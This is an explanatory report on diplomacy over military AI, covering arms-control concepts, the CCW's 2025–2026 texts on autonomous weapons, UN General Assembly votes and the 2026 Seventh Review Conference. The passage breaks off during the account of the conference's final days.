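# International Diplomacy on Military AI: Limiting Technologies and Managing Arms Races

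## The two approaches and the terms they use

Governments that negotiate over military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) pursue two different aims, and two events in November 2026 illustrate them. A conference on conventional weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that same week that people should be involved in major military decisions, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

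The technology-focused approach is diplomacy that restricts the development, possession, transfer or use of a defined technology or weapon. The dispute in Geneva, over whether the world needs new law to restrict a kind of weapon, falls under this approach. The arms-race-focused approach is diplomacy that manages how new technology affects rivalry, crises and the risk of war, whether or not it limits the technology. One example is the Shenzhen understanding, which, as Bessent described it, took no weapon away from either side. He said that competition over AI would not affect the understanding, and in the same interview he said he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead.

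A technology-focused agreement succeeds if armies give up the weapon it covers or use it only within the agreed limits. An arms-race-focused agreement can succeed even if both sides keep buying AI for their forces, as long as neither ends up in a war it did not want or spends heavily on weapons only because the other did.

### Arms control

Both approaches fall under arms control, which is restraint that states accept on their weapons or military conduct, by treaty or less formally. Disarmament, the elimination of weapons, is one form of it. Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", which included the level and character of armaments as well as their deployment and use. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, calls this a classic definition.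 Under it, two states that keep all their missiles but agree not to station them near a shared border are practising arms control.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin started with the relationship between enemies rather than with their weapons. They defined arms control to include any military cooperation between potential enemies that might make war less likely, limit its violence if it came, or reduce the cost of preparing for it. Péczeli (2024) notes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that they also argued arms control is compatible with deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening a costly response. In their view, a government could pursue both for the same national security reasons.

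The two conceptions overlap, but some measures fit one better than the other. A telephone line between two capitals fits Schelling and Halperin's definition very well because it may stop a war that neither side intends, but it fits Bull's badly because it does not restrain either side's armaments. Much of the arms-race-focused diplomacy on AI is of this sort, and readers who expect arms control to mean fewer weapons will tend to overlook it.

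Péczeli, who works at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, takes a strong version of Schelling and Halperin's position. Great powers, she writes, have often used arms control to preserve their own advantages, and they now rely on emerging technology too heavily to give it up. She would therefore leave the development of these technologies unrestricted and use arms control to put guardrails around their most destabilising applications. Researchers at Project Ploughshares would go further. They accept that AI has too many functions for anyone to foresee them all, but they hold that governments can still identify in advance the applications most likely to harm civilians. They would prohibit weapons that use AI to select and attack human targets, which they regard as a clear violation of international law. That legal claim is contested. Russia argued in Geneva that the existing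 laws of war already govern autonomous technologies.

Part of this disagreement is about what governments can check. Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Inspectors can count warheads and missiles, but they cannot count software in the same way, and much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Péczeli infers that states are unlikely to accept blanket bans on such technology, and for most military AI she prefers informal measures to treaties. A treaty is legally binding and can provide for inspections and a procedure for settling disputes, but it takes a long time to negotiate and is hard to revise when the technology changes. Governments can agree on an informal commitment sooner and adapt it more easily, but they can also drop it more easily, and without inspections a breach is harder to detect.

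### Strategic stability

The arms-race-focused approach borrows its main idea, strategic stability, from nuclear strategy. Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little incentive either to strike first or to build up their forces. The idea gained ground after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, having come close to nuclear war, saw the need for standing arrangements between them.

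Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first during a crisis. A government can safely wait, check its information and negotiate if it expects its nuclear forces to survive an attack, but waiting becomes dangerous if it fears losing them in the first hour. Its rival can work this out and so also has a reason to act early. Péczeli describes the incentive as pressure to use the weapons before losing them, and thinks an intrusion into the computers that support a country's nuclear forces could create it.

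Technologies that are neither nuclear nor weapons can also weaken crisis stability. In *Arms Control Tomorrow*, a report for the Arms Control Association, Bugos (2023) gives the example of unarmed surveillance drones. A country's second-strike forces, which it keeps for retaliation, are valuable because an enemy cannot find them, so drones that helped an enemy do so would weaken crisis stability.

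Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build more or newer weapons. It weakens when one side's new capability threatens to cancel out what the other already has, because the other side will naturally respond by building. One kind of stability can fall while the other rises. For example, a country that learns its rival's sensors have improved might buy more submarines to hide its missiles. This adds to the arms race, but it also gives the country less reason to fire first in a crisis, which makes both countries safer in that respect. A diplomat who wants stability may have to decide which kind matters more.

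### Three military uses of AI

"Military AI" covers many things, from translation to logistics. Three uses matter most to the diplomacy, and they raise different problems.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Bugos and the UN guidance that Jurist cites use much the same definition. A person launches the weapon but does not choose the particular target. For example, a soldier might send a drone over a stretch of front line, where it identifies an armoured vehicle and dives on it without anyone approving the strike. A drone that a pilot steers from the ground does not qualify, however sophisticated it is.

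A decision-support system is software that analyses data or recommends targets or actions but formally leaves the decision to a person. It might search a day's surveillance images and give an officer a list of suspected rocket launchers, ranked by urgency. The officer can accept or reject each one.

A person who formally makes a decision may not really control it. Bauer (2020), in *New technologies and armament*, wrote of an "illusion of human control", which arises when people receive so much information, or such complex information, and have so little time that they cannot think their response through. An officer with a few seconds for each name on the list is in that position. Bugos describes how an army could get there gradually. Commanders who have more data than they can read let AI sort it, then weigh the possible courses of action, then recommend one, and perhaps eventually carry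 it out. The boundary between a decision aid and a weapon that acts alone is hard to police because no single step turns one into the other.

The third setting, nuclear command and control, consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order, use or hold back nuclear weapons. Militaries could use AI in several parts of this system without giving it control over launches. For instance, software might analyze data from early-warning satellites and estimate whether a missile launch is under way. This is technically decision support, but it deserves its own category because a false alarm could lead to a nuclear exchange, and the people who receive the alarm would have only minutes to question it.

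Human control is the judgement and ability to intervene that people keep over a use of force. The phrase appears in the diplomacy on all three uses, often with an adjective. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to protect victims of war, asks for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. States disagree about how much control is enough. A commander who approves an operation in the morning and an operator who confirms every shot both have some control, but a rule that accepts the commander's approval as enough might not require anyone to confirm each shot.

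### Where governments negotiate

Most of this work takes place in four kinds of forum. The first is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties, meets in Geneva to draft text on autonomous weapons. The group decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The second is the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, where all UN members discuss disarmament and security. It can adopt resolutions by majority vote, but these are not legally binding on states. The third is bilateral talks between rivals such as the United States and China. The fourth is the series of summits on responsible use that began in The Hague in 2023, where governments are invited to endorse voluntary principles for armed forces that adopt AI.

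A forum's voting rule strongly affects what it can produce. On 29 October 2026, three weeks before the consensus in Geneva fell short of a treaty mandate, 163 countries voted for a resolution on AI weapons. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) treats the vote as evidence of broad support for international controls on these weapons. Such a vote shows what most governments want, but it cannot oblige the few that have the most advanced weapons to do anything.

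In past agreements, the forum has roughly matched the aim. The Cold War stability agreements that Project Ploughshares lists were all bilateral, between the United States and the Soviet Union. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions were open to every state, and campaigning organisations played a large part in them. The pattern makes sense because two rivals can stabilise their relationship without other states joining, whereas civilians need protection from any army that might fight near them.

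### What is restricted, and why

Humanitarian diplomacy and stability diplomacy differ in why governments want an agreement. This is a separate question from what the agreement restricts, so either approach may or may not involve banning weapons.

Some agreements limit a technology itself, through a ban or a ceiling on numbers. Others limit only its use, for example by ruling out certain targets or dangerous manoeuvres. An export control is a national or coordinated rule that forbids the transfer of a technology abroad or requires a licence for it. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or advance notice of an exercise, that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without restricting either side. Project Ploughshares treats all of these as complementary techniques that governments often combine.

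Project Ploughshares names two reasons, humanitarian protection and strategic stability. Humanitarian protection is the effort to spare both civilians and soldiers the worst effects of war. Any of the techniques can serve either purpose, as five agreements from the past century illustrate.

| Agreement | What it restricts | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | A use: chemical and biological weapons in war | Both |
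| Hotline Agreement (1963) | Nothing; it set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow | Stability |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Conduct: how US and Soviet ships and aircraft behaved near each other | Stability |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | A technology: defences against ballistic missiles | Stability |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | A technology: anti-personnel mines, including their production, stockpiling, transfer and use | Protecting people |

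The two approaches can overlap, as they did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty tightly limited a technology to preserve stability, because a country that doubted whether its missiles could get through the other side's defenses had a reason to build more of them. The approaches therefore differ in emphasis. A negotiator who cares only about the risk of war may still find that the best way to reduce it is to limit a particular technology.

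A single agreement can also have both humanitarian and strategic motives. According to Project Ploughshares, the conventions that ban biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) came both from horror at what these weapons do to people and from a strategic wish to stop their spread. Armies once considered landmines indispensable, but many governments came to reject them after a long campaign about the civilians whom mines had killed and maimed. Project Ploughshares suggests that negotiating such limits can itself lower the military value that governments see in a weapon. This is plausible for mines, for which armies had substitutes, but less so for AI, which many armed forces expect to build into nearly everything they do.

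Bauer, then director of studies at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, proposed basing new agreements on an aim, such as protecting civilians or preserving human control, instead of on a type of weapon. States could then apply the principle to any new technology. Ministries and treaties now divide weapons into nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional, and she pointed out that dangers such as a cyberattack on nuclear systems don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Agreements based on aims would be less precise, because an inspector can tell whether a depot holds landmines much more easily than whether an officer exercised real judgement.

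Unlike most principles, human control can serve either purpose. A person who must approve each strike may notice that a supposed command post is a clinic, and a person who must confirm a warning of nuclear attack may suspect a faulty sensor and wait. Both benefits depend on the person having the time and information to say no.

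## What a rule on autonomous weapons would forbid

Diplomats who want to turn the principle of human control into a rule on autonomous weapons must make five decisions. They must define the weapon and choose the stage at which to restrict it: development, production, transfer, deployment or use. They must then decide what to prohibit outright, what limits to place on everything else, and which duties to give governments, such as a legal review before an army adopts a weapon. A weak decision on one point can undermine the others. For example, a total ban achieves little if its definition leaves out the weapons that armies buy.

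The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a short example of such a rule. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian practitioner, cites it as proof that states can ban a weapon before its use spreads. Autonomous weapons are harder to define than lasers because autonomy is a way of operating that many weapons can have, some for only part of a flight.

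A pilot might steer a drone by radio for twenty minutes to a stretch of front line, where enemy jamming cuts the link. For the last thirty seconds, no person controls the drone. Software on board searches the camera image for anything that looks like an armoured vehicle, selects one and steers the drone into it.

### How the Geneva text describes the weapon

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on. The group adopted a final, non-binding version on 5 September 2026. The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described the weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

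Much of the debate over this description concerned whether to judge a weapon by what it can do or by what its makers built it to do. Ireland opposed adding the words "designed to", which it called a loophole, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. With those words in the rule, a manufacturer could exempt the drone by describing it as a piloted aircraft with a backup mode. Another United Nations transcript shows that, a few hours before the group adopted its report, the chair stated for the record that the test is a system's capability, not its purpose or primary function. On that reading, the drone counts as an autonomous weapon as soon as it receives the targeting software, even on flights when the radio link holds.

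Delegates also had to decide how far a person can narrow the choice of target before the weapon stops being autonomous. The drone still counts as autonomous if its crew give it only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and leave it to pick one. It does not count if the people behind the attack have determined a specific group of targets, such as, in the chair's example, a particular formation they had identified. So the rule would not apply if the pilot had locked the drone onto one tank before the jamming began and it kept homing on that tank. Many older "fire-and-forget" missiles work this way.

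Brazil, Ireland and Pakistan were uneasy about that exclusion. Ireland's representative argued that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the farther and longer a weapon travels. A commander might identify a column of tanks at dawn and launch weapons that arrive an hour later, when only farm vehicles are there. Brazil wanted the exclusion to take account of the moment and circumstances of the attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested changing "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". Bangladesh supported the change because a person would then have to determine each target, not just the group. The chair kept the original word order.

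South Korea suggested adding "lethal force" to the description. Panama objected that the laws of war protect people from injury as well as death, and also protect civilian property. The text keeps "lethal" in the weapon's name but also covers systems used only to injure people or destroy objects, such as a drone that attacks an unmanned radar station.

### What the text prohibits

The draft text takes what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the others. Switzerland's representative told the group on 3 September that he would judge the draft partly by whether it kept this approach, according to the United Nations transcript. The US representative applied the same test and thought the draft met it. The structure was therefore not the main dispute in September. However, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026)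 reports that in November states dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate for further work.

The December text has three main prohibitions:

- States may not use autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that no one could otherwise use in line with international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs conduct in war.
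- They may not use autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack they cannot anticipate and limit, as that law requires in the circumstances.
- They may not direct autonomous weapons at civilians or civilian objects.

The law already forbids armies to do most of these things with any weapon, autonomous or not. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it reflects existing legal obligations and creates no new ones. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was worried that the text would "merely restate" the law, and proposed additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

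The prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate comes closest to adding something to existing law, because it applies the general ban on indiscriminate attacks to particular machines. Over a front line that civilians left months ago, a commander might reasonably expect that anything a drone identifies as an armoured vehicle is one, but not over a town, where the software might confuse a tank with a tractor or a bus. The same drone is therefore lawful at the front and unlawful over the town, so the clause bans uses of a weapon more than a kind of weapon.

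The Red Cross wants two stricter rules. One would prohibit developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. The organisation finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police might use these weapons and that armed groups might acquire them. The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A tank remains a military object, but a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while carrying troops may be full of civilians again by the time a weapon reaches it.

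Under these rules the drone could still attack a tank with a crew inside, because the ban depends on the pattern the weapon is set to detect, not on whether anyone dies. The ban would apply if the drone's operators loaded software that recognised soldiers on foot.

Earlier drafts also went further than the final one on human control. A 2024 version prohibited using autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. That ban could have covered the drone directly. By December 2025, human control had moved from the prohibitions to the regulations.

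### What the text requires of the rest

The December text states that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" for autonomous weapons to comply with the law, and it lists measures that states "should" take to ensure such judgement and control. A responsible chain of command should operate the weapon, and a person should assess the legal obligations. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a person's involvement, for instance by learning in flight. Someone should be able to switch it off in time, or it should be able to destroy or disable itself.

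The last of these measures matters a great deal for the drone because no order to stop can reach it once jamming has cut the link. A timer that disables the warhead after ten minutes would meet the requirement. It is less certain whether the drone may switch from pilot to software. Türkiye reads the clause on changes to the mission as allowing autonomous functions within limits that a person authorised beforehand. On this reading, the switch is acceptable if a commander approved the backup mode before take-off. A commander who set a time limit, a search area two kilometres wide and a maximum of one strike would have exercised much of the control the text describes without ever seeing the target.

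Governments disagree about whether this is enough. Türkiye stated for the record that the text does not require constant, direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told a later meeting that states should choose their own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory talks.

The remaining clauses give governments duties before and after an attack. States should review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and review it again after any change that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. A software update that let the drone recognise supply trucks would probably require a new review. States should test weapons in realistic conditions, train the people who use them, and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must investigate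 possible violations of the law. People and states remain responsible throughout, because they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

### What the September session removed

The adopted report keeps a description of the weapon, a list of prohibitions, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Several provisions were cut during the final week, some in the last hours under pressure from the United States and Russia.

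| Subject | Earlier drafts | After the September session |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" from these when a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war | Paragraph deleted |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account at these stages | References deleted |
| Performance | Weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | All four terms deleted |
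| Ethics | Commanders should give ethical considerations due regard | Reference deleted |
| Applicable law | International law in general | International humanitarian law only |

All but the first of these changes come from a summary by Human Rights Watch (2026), which still judged the text a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations. Narrowing the applicable law matters most away from the battlefield. Human rights law permits police to use lethal force only as a last resort, but a text limited to the laws of war has little bearing on a police force that buys the drone.

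Removing "predictable" and "reliable" also weakened the surviving ban on unanticipated effects, which the Red Cross had paired with the performance standards. Commanders must still anticipate what the drone will do, and the chair said the report requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. But the report no longer names reliability as a standard the drone's makers must meet.

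US and Russian diplomats also secured the removal of a requirement that people review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. How much the removal matters depends on what the review would have involved. If a person had to check each target just before the strike, few weapons could have remained autonomous in practice, and the jammed drone could not have attacked at all. A requirement only to approve the kinds of target in advance would have added little to the limits commanders already set.

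### How other definitions treat the drone

US policy, set out in the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026), a legal scholar, points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the human role is part of the definition. The drone meets this definition. The directive does not ban it but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must also approve most such weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

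The directive's first version, from 2012, dealt with jamming explicitly. Designers of unmanned aircraft with semi-autonomous weapons had to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone without that safeguard needed the stricter review for autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but it had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Tan adds that several provisions of the 2023 directive resemble those deleted in Geneva.

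The Red Cross definition is almost the same as the American one, but the Red Cross would ban or strictly limit the weapons it covers, while the Pentagon mostly requires extra approval for them. The Geneva description adds the word "identify", which could narrow it, because a lawyer might argue that a weapon is not covered if a person identified the possible targets and the machine only chose among them.

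In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva group, China divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable systems and gave five characteristics of the unacceptable kind: they are lethal, operate without human intervention or control during their entire task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn from their surroundings so that their abilities grow beyond what people expected. Analysts generally read the paper as saying that a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable.

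Very few weapons would meet that test, and it is hard to see why a commander would want one that did. The drone is lethal, and nobody can stop it after the jamming starts, but it does not meet the test because a pilot controlled most of its flight, it looks for a particular kind of target, and it does not learn. It is not clearly acceptable either, because China's paper says people must be able to suspend an acceptable system at any time.

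| Definition | Does the drone count? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva text | Yes, even while a pilot is flying it | Lawful only where commanders can anticipate and limit its effects |
| US directive | Yes | Allowed after senior review |
| Red Cross | Yes | Banned if it looks for people; allowed against tanks and similar objects, within limits |
| China | Not as an unacceptable system | No ban; its place among acceptable systems is unclear |

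The broad definitions of the United States and the Red Cross lead to very different rules, so agreement on a definition would not bring the two sides much closer. China could support a ban on everything it calls unacceptable and give up almost nothing that its forces might want.

### Why most proposals restrict use

The Geneva text no longer refers to manufacture, design or development, so it is mainly about use. One legal reason is that the laws of war chiefly govern what armies do to people and property during a conflict. Whether a weapon is lawful often depends on where and how someone uses it, so it is difficult to ban the manufacture of a drone that would be lawful to use over a desert.

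Another difficulty is that a ban on development would have to separate forbidden work from permitted work that looks much the same. Camera recognition and navigation software are dual-use, and an army could make a piloted drone autonomous with a software update. Governments also want to study such weapons to defend against them. The December text allowed states to keep small numbers of otherwise forbidden systems for training and for developing countermeasures. Türkiye went further and insisted that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research and industry or require states to share source code or training data.

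The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer over its choice of verb. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" risked making existing obligations look optional. He suggested that the subject might return in future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the danger that exported systems end up with someone other than the intended recipient.

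These governments have a strong argument, because some controls on use depend on how the weapon was designed. A soldier at the front cannot add a reliable self-destruct timer to a drone, or a lock that keeps it inside a set area. If a drone lacks these features, a commander bound by a rule that applies only to use must either break the rule or not use the drone. Legal reviews partly address this problem, since the December text had states carry them out while studying, developing or acquiring a weapon. But not every country has the same duty to conduct them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to review new weapons, but neither the United States nor Türkiye is a party.

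### Why decision-support systems escape

Suppose the jamming fails and the drone keeps its link. The same software finds the same vehicle, draws a box around it on the pilot's screen and recommends a strike, and the pilot presses a button two seconds later. The attack is no longer autonomous because a human operator has intervened in selecting the target, although the pilot may have added very little to the software's choice. The drone remains covered because it can attack alone, but a drone without that capability would not be, even though its pilot could press the button just as quickly.

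Software that does not control a weapon is further outside the text. A program that ranks buildings for an air force to bomb does not engage targets itself, so it does not fit the description, however many strikes follow from its list. An officer might approve such a list without much thought. The clause on automation bias addresses that danger, but only for autonomous weapons.

Governments discuss these systems in other forums. SIPRI notes in its 2026 yearbook that policymakers have paid increasing attention since 2023 to military AI as a subject separate from autonomous weapons, mainly in UN bodies and at the summits on responsible use. According to Klare (2026), the UN held its first meeting on AI in the military domain in June 2026, which covered targeting and decision-making tools. The meeting was an informal exchange of views, and the United States did not attend.

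Decision-support software could also put an autonomous weapon outside the rule. The Geneva text excludes a weapon when the people planning an attack have, in the chair's words, "themselves determined" a specific group of targets. Suppose a program proposes a group of twelve vehicles, an officer approves it within seconds, and drones then hunt the vehicles without further human involvement. If that approval counts as determining the targets, the text covers neither the program nor the drones.

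## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

The parties to the CCW would have to make several more decisions to turn the expert group's non-binding text of September 2026 into law, and any single party can block each decision.

### How a proposal becomes a rule

The CCW is a framework treaty with few rules about particular weapons. States add such rules in protocols, each of which binds only the states that join it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined the protocol on blinding lasers, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the review conference's final document.

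Work on a new protocol begins with a mandate, a short passage in which the parties tell an expert group what to produce and by when. They issue mandates at their annual meetings or at a review conference, which they hold about every five years. The group adopts a report and sends it back to the parties, who decide what to do next. Diplomats argue at length over a single verb in a mandate because the wording limits what the group can deliver. A group that must "negotiate a protocol" has to aim for a treaty, while one that must "consider" measures can fulfil its mandate without creating new obligations for governments.

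Every decision in the Geneva negotiations requires consensus, even the adoption of an agenda. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that consensus began as an aspiration and became a requirement "without which action is impossible" (quoted in Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). The practice favours governments that are content with existing law, since they only have to withhold agreement to block changes. The parties last added a protocol in 2003, on explosive remnants of war.

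### From informal meetings to a draft text

Governments held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch. In December 2016, the Fifth Review Conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of the next year's annual meeting quotes this decision.

The group's first substantial product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. They do not bind states, and they leave open how much control a person must have, reflecting a dispute among states. *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, by the pro-treaty disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, reports that the United States and Russia objected at one session to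 naming human control as a critical issue for discussion.

Treaty supporters tried to start negotiations at the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 and failed. The parties instead told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned for a treaty since 2013, wrote that this fell "shockingly short" of what the world needed.

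In 2023 the parties gave the group the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and reporting to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026. A Dutch briefing, Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, called this "a carefully crafted formula". Governments could regard the elements as a first draft of a treaty or as the outline of a voluntary guide, depending on whether they wanted a treaty.

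The rolling text grew out of that mandate, and more states came to support using it as the basis for negotiations. In September 2025, Brazil called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations on behalf of 42 countries. A year later, more than 70 states took that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In a campaign briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half the membership.

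Some supporters worried about what they would have to concede to reach agreement. Austria warned in 2025 that accepting a poor definition to reach consensus could damage the discussions "for decades or even centuries", as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records. The United States replied that the group could have both quality and consensus. The group reached consensus a year later, after cutting the provisions on manufacture, reliability and ethics.

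### The votes in New York

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, whose First Committee has voted on autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiations" |
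| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | An advance to negotiations in the CCW |

Support stayed roughly level while the request became more demanding. The 2025 wording comes from the resolution that the UN General Assembly later adopted. Russia opposed all four texts, and the United States opposed only the last two. In October 2026, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted no, and China abstained.

The 163 governments that voted for the resolution do not necessarily all want a treaty, because it called for negotiations on "an instrument", a word that also covers voluntary guidelines. The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, but two EU diplomats told Politico that all four resisted binding rules in Geneva three weeks later, as relayed in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

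Stop Killer Robots' own count is a better measure of support for a treaty. Halfway through the review conference, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty. The campaign has an interest in a high number, but Swiss and British press reports also put support at around a hundred states.

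### What the main governments want

In a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best because governments could revise it as technology and military practice change, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if armies use them properly, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision is reasonable for technical standards, which may age quickly. It applies less well to a rule such as the Red Cross's proposed ban on targeting people, because that rule does not depend on how good the software is.

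Russia considers existing law sufficient. In a 2024 working paper, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and keep making decisions by consensus. Israel has also argued over the years that existing law is adequate, and that more precise weapons could help armies comply with it.

India voted against the 2023 resolution. It considers a binding instrument premature, and it thinks the CCW is the right place for the discussion because the militarily important states belong to it. India did not want a second process in New York to compete with the one in Geneva.

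China has said it could support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe, but only on the narrow class of weapons it calls unacceptable. This position lets China stand apart from both the United States and the treaty's supporters, and is consistent with its abstention in October.

Pakistan, unlike the other nuclear-armed states discussed here, has been among the treaty's firmest advocates. In 2013 it became the first state to call for a ban. It argues that these weapons would make wars easier to start and would destabilise regions where one side has better technology than the other. Its rivalry with India makes this concern immediate. Pakistan wants the treaty inside the CCW. Løvold reports that during the review conference Pakistan said the decision on a mandate "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

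Most supporters base their case on protecting civilians. They say that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, and that machines that choose their own targets raise questions those laws do not answer. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort in 2026. In a paper of 13 November, they proposed settling the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions beforehand. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, also called for urgent work on a binding instrument under the convention.

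Other European governments looked for a middle position. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany spoke of an "international instrument" without insisting on a protocol.

### The Seventh Review Conference

On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate that would have had states negotiate a protocol and complete a draft by 2028. His timetable was slower than the seven states wanted but much faster than the American one.

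| Mandate | Product | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 days a year |
| Seven-state proposal | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer's proposal | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal nature is open | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

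The first dispute was over observers' right to speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. On 12 and 13 November, at two smaller CCW meetings, Russia refused to accept the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Under these conditions, the chair would have to stop the whole observer session if any party complained of a breach. Løvold reports that Ireland called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and that even the United States objected to the conditions. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda.

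Russia repeated the objection when the review conference opened on Monday 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The other delegations could not outvote it, so they continued the talks informally in private. Russia also kept the EU and other observers out of these talks. The parties did not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure that week.

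Schialer's proposal had the backing of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. This counted for little because the drafters were looking for words that nobody would reject. Løvold followed the successive versions. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is the most detailed of the final two days:

- By Thursday evening the main provisions were in square brackets, the sign that delegations have not agreed on them. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". A further sentence suggested that the result would mostly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary".
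- On Friday afternoon the text proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant, since the CCW is itself a framework with protocols.
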